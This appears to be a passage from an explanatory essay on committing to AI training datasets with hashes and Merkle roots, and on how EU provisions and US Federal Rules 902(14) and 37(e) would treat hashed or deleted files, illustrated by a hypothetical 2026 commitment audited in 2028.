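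None of the European or Californian provisions described here appears to require hashing weights, training data or code. The closest thing is a line in the documentation form of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It is for evidence that the model is authentic, with a secure hash as one example for downloadable models. Such a hash would identify a released model but not its training data.

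### Hashes and lost files in US courts

Two federal court rules show how the law can deal with hashed files and missing ones. Neither was written for AI.

Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party authenticate a copy of electronic data without calling a witness. Instead, a qualified person can certify in writing that a process of digital identification showed the copy to be genuine. The committee that drafted the rule gives matching hash values as the usual method. The other side must receive notice so that it has a fair chance to object.

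The certificate settles only whether the copy is authentic. The other side can still argue that the contents are false or that somebody else put them on the disk. Similarly, a court would presumably accept that the bytes of a committed dataset match without accepting that the developer trained on them. The rule also doesn't require anyone to have published the hash earlier. An expert can hash a disk and its copy on the same afternoon, which doesn't show what was on the disk two years before.

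Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a party loses an electronic file it should have kept for a current or expected lawsuit, didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can impose severe sanctions only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the file, so even gross carelessness isn't enough. It can then presume that the file was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against the party.

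This rule is much more lenient than the one in Shavit's proposal, where failure to open a commitment counts as a breach. It protects honest companies whose disks fail, but the other side must prove intent.

### A dataset committed in 2026 and demanded in 2028

Suppose a developer finishes collecting a 10 TB training set of a billion documents in June 2026. The developer gives each document a nonce, computes a Merkle root, writes the root and the number of documents into a text file, and signs the file through Sigstore. In March 2028 an auditor working for the European Commission wants to know whether the developer's public summary of its data is true.

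The auditor starts with the log. The developer's certificate expired in 2026, but the log proves that it was valid when the developer signed, so the auditor knows that the developer published this root in June 2026. The Commission can identify the dataset unambiguously by naming the root in its request.

The developer supplies the documents and 32 GB of nonces, preferably in a trusted cluster to keep the data secret. At 1 GB per second, hashing 10 TB takes a little under three hours. If the result matches the root, the auditor has exactly the documents the developer committed to in 2026 and can compare them with the summary.

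The developer may have deleted 100 documents since then because people asked it to remove their personal data. It can give the auditor the old hashes of those documents instead, along with the deletion requests, and the auditor can see which 100 positions are missing.

Or the developer may have lost the nonces, or converted the whole collection to a new format in 2027 and thrown away the original files. The auditor can then read the documents but has no proof that they are the ones from 2026.

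If the dataset is gone, the auditor can't tell whether it ever existed, because a root looks like a random number. The Commission could try to fine the developer for failing to comply with its request. The developer might answer that it withheld nothing, because it no longer had the data and no rule required it to keep them. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to keep their model documentation for ten years, but that documentation only describes the data.

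In an American court, the outcome would depend on when and why the developer deleted the files. Say a novelist threatens in September 2027 to sue over the use of her book, and sues the following year:

```
deletion                                  under Rule 37(e)
January 2027, routine clean-up            no sanction
December 2027, by carelessness            measures to repair the harm
December 2027, to hide it from the court  court may presume the file

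was unfavourable, or decide

the case against the developer
```

The commitment could help either side. If a contractor still has a backup, anyone with the nonces can check it against the root. A match shows that nothing is lost, so Rule 37(e) no longer applies and the novelist can search for her book. If no backup exists, she may have to prove what the developer intended when it deleted the files. A licence or contract could avoid this by adopting Shavit's rule and setting how long the developer must keep the files.
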